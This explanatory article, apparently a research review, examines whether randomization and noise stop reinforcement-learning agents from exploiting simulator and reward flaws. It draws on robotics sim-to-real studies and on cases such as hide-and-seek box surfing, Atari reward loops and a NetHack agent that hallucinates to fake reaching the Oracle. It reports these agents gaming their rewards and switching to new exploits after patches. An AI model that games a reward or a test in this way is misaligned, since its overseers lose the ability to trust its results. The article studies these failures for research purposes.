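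In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas to train robot arms inside a video-generating model. They found that the model sometimes showed a successful grasp when the same movements failed in reality, so the policy was rewarded for movements that didn't work. To limit such errors, they started many simulated runs close to the critical moment of a task, which gave the errors less time to build up. Partway through training, they also updated the model with 1,000 new recordings of the current policy.

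Jiang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trained in a fixed video model, giving both methods 2,500 recordings for each group of tasks. On a standard set of manipulation tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. The earlier method raised this to 50.9 percent and the new one to 69.5 percent. On the longest tasks, the earlier method did not improve on the initial 13.8 percent, while the new one reached 35.8 percent. The new method also used a better video model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preventing exploits. It also had to collect more data from the target environment during training, which Jakobi's randomization and Wellmer and Kwok's dropout do not require.

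## Domain randomization in robotics

Roboticists who use domain randomization train a policy in thousands of simulators that differ slightly in friction, masses and delays. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot. As in Jakobi's method, training should no longer favor a trick that works only at one value of friction.

Let ξ stand for the settings of one simulator, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the program draws them. Let J(π, ξ) be the average return of policy π in that simulator. Ordinary training maximizes J(π, ξ) for a single ξ. Domain randomization, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) define it in their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, maximizes the average over the whole distribution:

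J(π) = E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

### One training episode

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. A single episode went as follows:

1. The program picked a target and drew new values for the simulator's settings. The puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms, its friction coefficient was between 0.1 and 5, and each link of the arm weighed between a quarter and four times its normal weight.
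2. The policy chose 100 actions over about four seconds. At every step, the program added random error to what the policy observed. It also made each action last slightly longer than the planned 40 milliseconds, by a random amount, to imitate the delays of a real controller.
3. Each step earned a reward of 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 if it was not.
4. The program stored the episode, then used a batch of stored episodes to adjust the policy. The next episode began with new settings.

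Training took about 100 million steps, or roughly a million episodes, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in eight hours.

The masses and friction stayed the same throughout an episode, while the sensor error and timing changed at every step. Most researchers randomize physical parameters once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues note that this choice has no rigorous justification. Changing them at every step can make objects move for no physical reason. If the cubes in a stack keep changing size, for example, they will lose contact or overlap, and the stack will shift.

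Random timing and sensor error interfere with exploits that need precision. Friction stays fixed within an episode but varies between episodes, so an exploit that needs a certain friction coefficient works only in the episodes that have it.

Everything in this example except the sensor error belongs to *dynamics*, meaning how the world responds to an action. Researchers can also randomize a simulator's *appearance*, such as its colors, textures, lighting and camera positions. Appearance matters a great deal for networks that interpret camera images, but it has no effect on a physics exploit, because a robot that can pass through a wall can still do so if the wall changes color.

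*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a network that estimated the position and orientation of a Rubik's Cube from three camera images, after training only on simulated pictures. The table shows average errors for the best of three training runs of each version.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
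|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized appearance | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Fixed appearance | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

Guessing an orientation at random gives an average error of about 126 degrees. The network trained on images with a fixed appearance was therefore useless on real photographs, even though it estimated orientation better than the other network in simulation.

### Real-robot tests with and without randomization

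Researchers measure how much randomization helps a policy by training one version with it and another without it, then running both on the robot. Peng and colleagues also tried fixing some settings while randomizing the rest. The table gives their success rates as counts. Only a policy with memory can use information from earlier steps.

| Randomized in training | Memory | Successes on the real arm |
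|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | 25 of 28 |
| Everything except link masses | Yes | 14 of 22 |
| Everything except puck friction | Yes | 13 of 27 |
| Everything except action timing | Yes | 5 of 17 |
| Everything except observation noise | Yes | 3 of 12 |
| Everything | No | 8 of 12 |
| Nothing | No | 0 of 10 |

The policy trained without randomization had no memory, so the fair comparison is with the other policy without memory, which succeeded in 8 of 12 trials. Among the policies with memory, performance fell most when training left out the two disturbances that changed at every step. It fell less when training held the masses or the friction constant.

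A second set of tests used OpenAI's robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained policies to turn a block to one orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds to reach an orientation, or completed 50 rotations. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Left out of training | Mean rotations | Median rotations |
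|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Random physics, such as friction and mass | 3.5 | 2 |
| Effects missing from the simulator | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 |

The fourth row refers to effects the physics engine did not include, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and small stray forces on the block. The researchers added rough, random versions of them. Leaving out observation noise made little difference, probably because the motion-tracking system was very accurate. When the policy relied on cameras instead, leaving out the noise reduced the median from 11.5 rotations to 3.5.

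Andrychowicz and colleagues chose their parameter ranges by hand. The Rubik's Cube project replaced this with *automatic domain randomization*, which starts from a single simulator based on measurements of the robot. From time to time, it sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly.

The researchers first compared the two methods on the block task, again with ten real trials for each policy. They measured the simulation scores in simulators with the hand-chosen ranges.

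| Policy | Mean rotations in simulation | Mean rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |

The first two policies scored about the same in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. The simulation score predicted transfer poorly, as did the score in the learned model of Doom.

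For the Rubik's Cube, the best policy had to make 43 rotations and flips in a row, equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube. It averaged 26.8 of these moves and completed the sequence in two of ten trials. That policy was trained for months, so its advantage over the others did not come from wider randomization ranges alone.

The last two rows of the table are a reason to treat all these comparisons with caution. The same policy averaged 18.8 rotations in one year and 4.0 in the next, presumably because the robot had changed. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) reports eight runs of one Rubik's Cube policy on three hands in varying states of repair, with averages ranging from 4.3 to 20.3. In the 2018 block experiments, the researchers alternated between the policies on a single robot, which makes their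 comparison more trustworthy.

*DeXtreme* (2022), which used a different robot hand, found that policies trained with the same randomization but different random seeds varied considerably in real-world performance. The 2018 study trained only one policy for each row of its table, so chance may explain some of the differences between rows. Even so, the difference between a median of 13 rotations and a median of 0 is large, and the puck experiments had a similar result.

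The idea that more randomization is always better has less support. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba tested policies from successive stages of automatic randomization, giving each one 20 trials on the robot hand. As the randomization ranges widened between two stages, the average fell from 3.15 to 2.55 rotations in one training run and rose from 3.35 to 3.95 in another. Neither change was statistically significant.

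None of these experiments counted exploits. A policy trained in a single simulator may fail on the robot because it exploited a glitch, or because it learned a legitimate way to push a puck in a simulator whose friction was slightly wrong. Successful transfer is therefore only indirect evidence that randomization prevents exploits. It shows that the policy does not need a flaw that exists only in the simulator, but not that it would have used one without randomization.

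Transfer also cannot rule out exploits of a flawed reward. The puck policy learned to press on one side of the puck and partly tip it up before sliding it to the target. This was acceptable because the puck ended up in the right place. If the designers had wanted the puck to stay flat, the same behavior would have been an exploit of the reward, and varying the physics would not have fixed the reward.

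### Simulator exploits and what removed them

A few papers describe a particular exploit and how researchers dealt with it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied Habitat, a simulator in which robots learn to navigate buildings. They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then tested nine policies in both the copy and the real room.

When a simulated robot hit a wall, the Habitat simulator let it slide along the surface. Agents learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through places where a robot could not fit. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18, largely because of sliding. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84.

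*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) explains that sliding is common in video game engines because it makes movement smoother for human players. The navigation challenge in that paper turned it off. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that most of the published programs it checked had done the same, but one still used the default setting, which allows sliding, even though the flaw has a one-line fix.

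Randomizing masses, friction or wall colors would not have removed the shortcut, because every simulator would have had the same collision rule. Researchers could have randomized the rule itself, so that walls stopped the robot in some episodes and let it slide in others. But they would first have had to notice the problem, and by then it was easier to turn sliding off. Randomization is more useful when designers know that a value is uncertain but cannot determine it, as with the friction of a worn joint.

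Robotic assembly has a similar problem because fast simulators sometimes let solid parts pass into each other, and an agent can learn to exploit this. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to insert pegs into holes only 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters wider than the pegs, so an overlap of 1 millimeter would be larger than the gap.

Tang and colleagues did not try to make the overlaps less predictable. They measured the deepest overlap in each episode, d, and threw out episodes in which it exceeded 1 millimeter. For the rest, they multiplied the return by

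1 − tanh(d/ε)

where ε sets how quickly the penalty grows. With no overlap, the episode keeps its full return. When d equals ε, it keeps about 24 percent.

The researchers tested each version in simulation, with 5,000 attempts. Policies trained with both the filter and the weighting inserted the peg in about 85 to 88 percent of attempts, even when the researchers counted only insertions with less than 0.5 millimeters of overlap. Policies trained with only one of the two, or neither, succeeded in less than 40 percent of attempts.

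The untreated policy did badly even when insertions with deep overlaps counted as successes. So exploiting the flaw did not reliably earn reward, and the flaw may have done most of its harm by interfering with learning. The full system later completed real assembly tasks with success rates of 83 to 99 percent over 600 trials. Its training varied the starting positions and added noise to the observations for insertion, but left the physics fixed.

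### Why good scores in sampled simulators are too optimistic

Even when randomization varies the right things, training can use only a finite sample of simulators. It favors policies that suit that sample unusually well, so their performance on the sample overestimates their performance across the full range of simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*.

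Suppose the program draws n simulators, ξ₁ to ξₙ. The average score of a policy in this sample is

Ĵₙ(π) = [J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ)]/n

The simulation optimization bias is

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π)

The first term is the best score any policy achieves in the sample, averaged over all possible samples. The second is the best score any one policy can achieve over the full distribution. The bias is never negative, because the best policy in the first term can differ from sample to sample. The bias tends to shrink as n grows.

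A separate quantity, the *optimality gap*, measures how far a given policy falls short of the best one over the full distribution:

G(π) = max J(π′) − J(π)

where π′ ranges over all policies.

As an illustration, imagine a walking robot that can learn three gaits. Half of all simulators have slippery floors and half have sticky ones.

| Gait | Score on slippery floors | Score on sticky floors | True average |
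|---|---|---|---|
| Skating | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Stomping | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Shuffling | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Shuffling is the best gait overall, with a true average of 70 points. But if the program draws one simulator and its floor is slippery, skating wins with 100 points. Skating's true average is 60, so the robot's optimality gap is 10 points. The bias is 30 points, because the best score in any one simulator is 100 and the best true average is 70. A larger sample of simulators is less likely to consist mostly of one kind of floor.

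| Simulators drawn | Average winning score in the sample | Bias | Average optimality gap of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 70.0 | Less than 0.1 | 0.1 |

In practice, nobody can calculate the true gap, because that would require the best policy for an unlimited number of simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters estimate it from a sample:

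Ĝₙ(π) = max Ĵₙ(π′) − Ĵₙ(π)

On average, this estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly the simulation optimization bias. For example, shuffling has a true gap of 0, but in any single simulator another gait beats it by 30 points. The estimate is therefore pessimistic, which makes it suitable for a safety check.

Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses the estimate to decide when to stop training:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
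2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from a copy of the candidate and train it further to produce a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and the same noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. Resample these differences many times to get an upper confidence limit on the average gap.
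5. Stop if the limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

A large gap means that reference policies, which are tuned to the new simulators, can do much better there than the candidate. This suggests that the candidate was fitted too closely to the simulators it was trained on. Sometimes the candidate beats a reference policy in one of the new simulators, because training doesn't always find the best solution. The algorithm then looks for another reference policy that beats the candidate in that simulator, and records a gap of zero if there is none.

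Muratore and his coauthors tested SPOTA on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. SPOTA's policies usually worked, but so did those of EPOpt, an earlier method that also randomizes the simulator. The tests therefore support randomization more than they support SPOTA's stopping rule.

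The rule also requires a lot of computation, since the algorithm trains several reference policies in every round and then discards them. And it assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulators, which its inventors acknowledge nobody can guarantee.

That assumption is crucial for detecting exploits. If every simulator let the robot slide along walls, the candidate and reference policies could all learn to slide. The estimated gap might then be close to zero, and SPOTA would accept the policy. The algorithm can detect a policy that depends on the quirks of some simulators, but not one that depends on a flaw they all share.

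Many robotics projects also sample far more simulators than SPOTA does in its early rounds. The puck policy, for example, trained in about a million. With that many, the finite sample is probably a smaller problem than an incorrect randomization range or a physical effect missing from the simulator.

### Policies that adapt to their simulator

A policy with memory can infer the properties of the simulator it is in. If a block turns more slowly than expected, for example, it may be heavier than usual, and the policy can adjust its grip.

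Memory seems to help on real robots. The puck policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, and the one without it in 8 of 12. A third policy, given the last eight states and actions, succeeded in 14 of 20. On the block task, Andrychowicz and colleagues measured a median of 13 rotations with memory and 3 or 3.5 without it, though they ran these tests at different times. Memory made no difference in a simulator with no randomization, which suggests that policies used it mainly to adapt.

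The researchers also found that after five seconds of handling a block, the network had enough information in its memory to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tested adaptation more directly, with 10,000 simulated trials. The policy needed about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube, but only about 4 seconds after practice. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint in the hand, the policy failed more often at first and then improved, but it never did quite as well as a policy that had started the trial with a disabled joint.

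Adaptation is a good way to handle real differences between robots, but it complicates the case against exploits. Take the earlier example of a glitch worth 1,000 points in a game where intended play scores 300, and suppose the glitch works in only one simulator out of ten. A policy that cannot tell the simulators apart should learn the intended behavior. A policy that can tell them apart could use the glitch where it works and play as intended elsewhere. Its average would be

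0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 300 = 370

The policy would then have learned the exploit despite the randomization. Even if checking for the glitch lowered its score by up to 70 points per episode, the policy would still do at least as well as one that always played as intended.

On a real robot, a policy that correctly recognized that the glitch was absent would behave as intended. But it could mistake the robot for one of the simulators with the glitch, or it might check for the glitch by making a movement that is harmless in software but damages hardware. This example is hypothetical, and the experiments with the puck and the hand did not test for such behavior.

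Changing the physics at every step would make it harder for a policy to identify its simulator, but it would also remove the benefit of adapting to a real robot, whose mass and friction stay roughly constant during a task.

### Slower training and cautious robots

Without randomization, learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half on OpenAI's computers. With randomization, it took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours. Most of the extra time went into learning to cope with different physics.

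A policy that has to succeed everywhere may also become too cautious. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to walk, trot and pace. Its top trotting speed was 1.1 meters per second without randomized physics. With randomized physics, it was 0.9, both in simulation and on the robot.

More surprisingly, the policies worked on the real robot despite being trained without randomized physics. A trotting policy could carry an extra 10 kilograms and tolerate a 16-millisecond delay, although it had trained with neither. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot, so Xie and colleagues looked for design differences between the earlier work and their own.

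The researchers found that two design choices mattered. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the robot's motors were fairly soft, so a leg could give way when it hit the ground unexpectedly. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the motors stiffer, the robot failed even if they had randomized the physics during training. In one case, randomization seemed to hurt performance. Without the velocity estimate, the simulated robot could carry an extra 18 kilograms after ordinary training but only 9 after randomized training, even though the randomization had varied body mass.

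The study provides a strong argument against randomizing everything by default, but weaker evidence about exploits. Laikago was rewarded for following a rough reference motion for each gait, which left it little freedom to move in strange ways. An agent rewarded only for distance would have more opportunities to exploit the simulator. Xie and colleagues also tested only one policy per gait on the real robot to avoid damaging it, and they expect running and jumping to be harder to transfer.

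Randomization did help in one experiment with the Laikago robot. The policy trained without it fell when the delay between choosing an action and carrying it out exceeded 17 milliseconds. After training with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other changes to the physics, a policy could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. Laikago's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it did not need the extra tolerance, but a robot with a longer delay might.

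Xie and colleagues therefore recommend first testing a policy in altered simulators, then randomizing only the parameters that cause problems. This would save time and avoid making the policy needlessly cautious. But like SPOTA, this method would miss a policy that exploits a flaw that all the simulators share, because the policy would pass every test.

Testing in a different physics engine might expose such a flaw. Muratore and his coauthors note in their 2021 review that engines model friction and contact differently, and that these differences showed up when researchers moved a policy from one engine to another. A policy that relies on one engine's contact errors could therefore fail in a second engine before anyone risks damaging a real robot. But if both engines let the robot slide along walls, the policy would pass in both.

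## Exploits that survive randomness

Randomness is supposed to make exploits yield so little reward that intended play becomes the best policy. This can fail if an exploit *survives*, meaning that it still yields enough reward under noise for agents to learn it. It can also fail through displacement, when noise ruins one exploit and agents switch to another.

Researchers can show survival by training agents with noise and observing them use an exploit, but showing displacement requires a comparison. Suppose a game has a glitch that needs exact timing and a reward loop that does not. Researchers train 20 agents under each of three conditions and record what each agent mainly does. The numbers in this table are invented.

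| Main behavior | No noise | Noise | No noise, glitch patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward loop | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Intended play | 4 | 6 | 7 |

These results would show displacement, because noise stopped agents from using the glitch but most of them learned the loop instead. If 17 of the 20 noise-trained agents had played as intended, the assumption would have held. Patching the glitch has much the same effect as adding noise, so agents seem to turn to the loop simply because the glitch is gone. If the loop had stayed rare in the patched game, noise would have had to make it more attractive in some other way, perhaps by making intended play harder.

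The Atari comparisons of agents trained with and without sticky actions report only scores, so they can't fill in a table like this one.

### Reward loops under sticky actions

Some exploits in Atari games have survived action noise. Toromanoff and colleagues trained all their agents with the usual 25 percent chance of a repeated action. In some games, an agent quickly found a loop that kept giving a small reward and stayed in it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, for example, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. The researchers saw very similar behavior in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

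Sticky actions do little to disrupt a loop like this. At the usual stickiness, each change of action arrives a third of a frame late on average. A lap with 10 changes of direction would take about 3 frames longer, less than 2 percent of a 200-frame lap. Unless a late turn kills the agent, the next lap earns the same reward.

The benchmark's rules didn't interrupt the loops either. Toromanoff and colleagues ended an episode early only if the agent went five minutes without any reward, so they never cut off an agent that collected a small bonus on every lap.

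In CoastRunners, circling earned the boat a higher score than human players got. The Bank Heist loop instead kept the agent from reaching a good score, and the agent never learned the better play that was available. The assumption that intended play remains can therefore fail even when intended play would earn more, because training may stop at the first steady source of reward.

Reward clipping probably contributes to this, because it can make finishing a level worth no more than picking up one bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues describe an agent that learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. The game gives one large reward for a run of strikes, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down pins one at a time earns many separate rewards. Noise doesn't remove this incentive, because it comes from how the training program records the score.

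Toromanoff and colleagues don't say how many training runs ended in loops, and they didn't train matching agents without sticky actions, so their results show that loops survive this noise, but not whether the noise makes them more or less common.

### Shortcuts in Pong and Kangaroo

Researchers have also looked for *shortcuts*, policies that rely on a cue that happens to accompany success in training. A shortcut is not always an exploit, since the agent may be achieving the intended goal. But shortcuts show which regularities an agent can still depend on when its actions are noisy.

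The best-known example comes from Pong. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position themselves by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Sticky actions don't remove this cue, because they disturb the agent's moves but not the rule that the opponent follows.

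In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested for shortcuts by changing Atari games slightly. They couldn't edit the games' code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while the games ran. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which makes its paddle useless as a guide. The table shows average scores for some of their changes. At least three people played each game.

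| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

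In the changed game, the Pong agent went from winning easily to losing badly, although an agent trained on that version did well. The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can punch monkeys for points on the way. With the monkeys removed, the trained agent scored nothing, but so did an agent trained without monkeys from the start. The original agent may have learned only to punch monkeys, or agents of this kind may rarely find the joey without other rewards along the way.

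Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a larger test with agents trained at a stickiness of 0.25. They chose one change for each of 15 games, usually one that should make the game easier, and had about 130 people play both versions. People improved in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the best of the agents that learned from screen images, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the others lost more. They also report that agents in Kangaroo put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Toromanoff and colleagues found a reward loop in the same game, so two teams have now seen agents neglect its goal under sticky actions.

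Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their conclusion is convincing for Pong, where the change removes one particular cue. In other games, an agent that doesn't rely on shortcuts may still do badly because the screen looks unfamiliar. The study also includes no agents trained without sticky actions, so it can't show whether noise made shortcuts more or less common.

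Pong would suit that comparison because an agent can also win there apparently by relying on exact repetition. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After mapping which parts of the screen affected the agent's choices, the researchers concluded that it seemed to exploit the game's determinism with a precise series of actions. Sticky actions should make that series unreliable without affecting the paddle cue. Researchers could train agents with and without sticky actions, count how often each agent wins points by repeating the same moves, and then measure how much its score falls against the lazy enemy. If agents trained with sticky actions repeated moves less often but lost more of their score against the lazy enemy, the noise would have replaced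 reliance on exact repetition with reliance on the paddle cue.

### Exploits in worlds that change

Varying the world disturbs an agent much more than repeating some of its actions. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game and leaves many outcomes to chance. The 2021 NetHack Challenge also varied the starting character from game to game, but many programs still stayed on the early levels.

Dharna and colleagues describe this strategy as one that agents learned. The organizers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), suggests that much of it came from people. It calls the restriction to the top levels intentional, and the three best programs overall were hand-coded. The winner of the neural track also kept to the first level, but it used a neural network only for fighting and followed hand-written rules for everything else. The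 strategy clearly worked despite a great deal of randomness, but the competition is weak evidence that learning agents discover it on their own.

The variety may even have encouraged programs to stay near the surface. No program won the game, so the organizers ranked the programs by median score across thousands of games. Hambro and colleagues observed that this gave teams a strong incentive to look after their weaker characters, and staying near the surface protects those characters from dangerous monsters.

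For example, suppose 40 percent of characters are strong and 60 percent are weak. A program that explores deeper levels scores 30,000 with a strong character and 500 with a weak one. A program that stays near the surface scores 3,000 with either.

| Strategy | Strong character only, median | All characters, median | All characters, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 30,000 | 500 | 12,300 |
| Stay near the surface | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

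With one strong character, exploring is clearly better than staying near the surface. When the character varies, staying near the surface gives a higher median score than exploring but a lower mean. The real competition had no version with a fixed character, so nobody can tell how much rotating characters contributed. Hambro and colleagues suggest changing the scoring, perhaps by giving credit for reaching milestones.

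Variation also fails to separate two goals that always go together. Delfosse and colleagues cite CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, where agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of reaching the coin. The two goals coincided during training, so varying the rest of the level could not have separated them.

The hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) are the best example of *learned* exploits in a randomized environment. Each arena had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The walls, rooms, box shapes and agents' starting positions varied at random from game to game.

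After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to surf on boxes. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, so a seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Although the layout changed in every game, the simulator always let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that held on to the box beneath it carried the box along.

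The hiders' trick of pushing ramps out through the walls is more surprising, since it needs just the right angle. The agents could observe where the objects were, so they could line up a ramp wherever it started. An exploit can therefore need a precise movement and still work from varied starting conditions. Noise in the agents' movements might have stopped the ramp trick, but Baker and colleagues don't report testing this.

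"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" reports tests with less environment randomization. With full randomization, the agents went through six stages: chasing, building forts, using ramps to get into the forts, locking the ramps away, surfing on boxes, and locking the boxes to prevent surfing. The table shows how many stages they reached with less randomization.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
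|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Surfing appeared only in the three most varied versions. In two of the less varied ones, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields, which Baker and colleagues also list as unwanted. The amount of variety therefore affected which exploit the agents learned, a result close to displacement.

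The task changed along with the amount of randomness, though, because only the versions with surfing had walls. The least varied version produced neither exploit. The table records which strategies appeared, not how often agents used them.

Baker and colleagues think variety helped because tool use is hard to discover, and varied arenas made agents more likely to discover it. Engineers who vary an environment to prevent exploits may therefore also help agents find them.

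### When chance helps the exploit

Some exploits depend on randomness. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues on a NetHack task that requires reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than expected. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen changes appearance at random at each step. A nearby monster often ended up looking like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as success.

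While the agent hallucinates, nearby monsters take on a new random appearance at each step, so the longer it waits, the more likely one is to look like the Oracle. For illustration, if a nearby monster had a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle at each step, the agent would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one match in 1,000 steps. Waiting wouldn't help if monsters always kept the same false appearance. The dungeon's random layout didn't prevent the exploit either, since the agent could search each new first level for a mold.

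Novelty rewards, which are bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, are especially vulnerable to chance. Researchers often use them because many games offer few other rewards early on. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stopped in one part of the first town, where watching the changing combinations of moving water, flowers and people earned more reward than traveling to the next town.

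Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. Adding observation noise would probably have made the problem worse, because with noise strong enough to pass the threshold, the agent could earn the bonus anywhere, even in front of a blank wall.

Sticky actions can cause similar trouble. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) calls them a source of "stochastic traps" for agents that seek out what they cannot predict. Suppose such an agent earns a reward equal to the squared error in its prediction of the next screen. If the chosen action would lead to one screen and a repeat of the old action to another, a distance d away, even the best prediction has an average squared error of

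ς(1 − ς)d²

At the usual stickiness, the error is about 0.19d². In a deterministic game, it would fall to zero once the agent had learned what each action does, but sticky actions keep it above zero because the agent can't predict which actions will repeat. The bonus stays highest where a repeat most changes what happens next, so the agent has a lasting reason to go there.

Whether an agent is rewarded for the randomness itself depends on how the program measures novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) combined a novelty reward with sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. The novelty reward is the error of a network trained to match the output of a second, fixed network on the same screen. Because this method doesn't predict the next screen, an unpredictable repeat is not in itself a source of reward.

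### New exploits after a patch

Agents do move from one exploit to another when developers remove the first, so it is plausible that noise could also make them switch. The hide-and-seek agents found box surfing and the ramp trick after the researchers patched the environment to stop the hiders from running away forever. Neither team had much reason to learn anything else while the hiders could always escape, though the patch may not have made the later exploits more rewarding than before.

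The StarCraft II experiment seems to offer another example, but the accounts of it conflict. The researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and attacked again for the same reward. Agents in the same project also learned the escape described at the start, which left the fighting to the game's built-in AI.

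At one point, Dharna and colleagues write that the agents found this escape after the researchers had patched the shield loophole. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, places the escape in the "first experiments", when the agents received no extra rewards for intermediate steps such as damage. If so, the escape may have come first. In both accounts, different rewards went with different exploits. Without a reward for damage, farming shields earns nothing, while handing over control can still win the battle. Neither account involves added noise, so the case isn't evidence that noise has the same effect as a patch.

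Even without a patch or noise, agents sometimes give up an exploit because they become good enough at intended play that it earns more reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by selecting the item in a menu and closing the menu too soon. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. One version of the agent learned this trick and never managed to make a pickaxe, which requires a real crafting table. Another version, which had first learned from the opening minutes of human games, avoided the trick and made better tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reach the more valuable items often enough, the trick lowers its total score.

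### Why noise leaves an imperfect proxy hackable

Mathematics also gives reason to expect that some form of gaming will remain possible. As described at the start, Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in both noisy and deterministic environments. The theorem covers a particular kind of noise only if the theorem's conditions are met.

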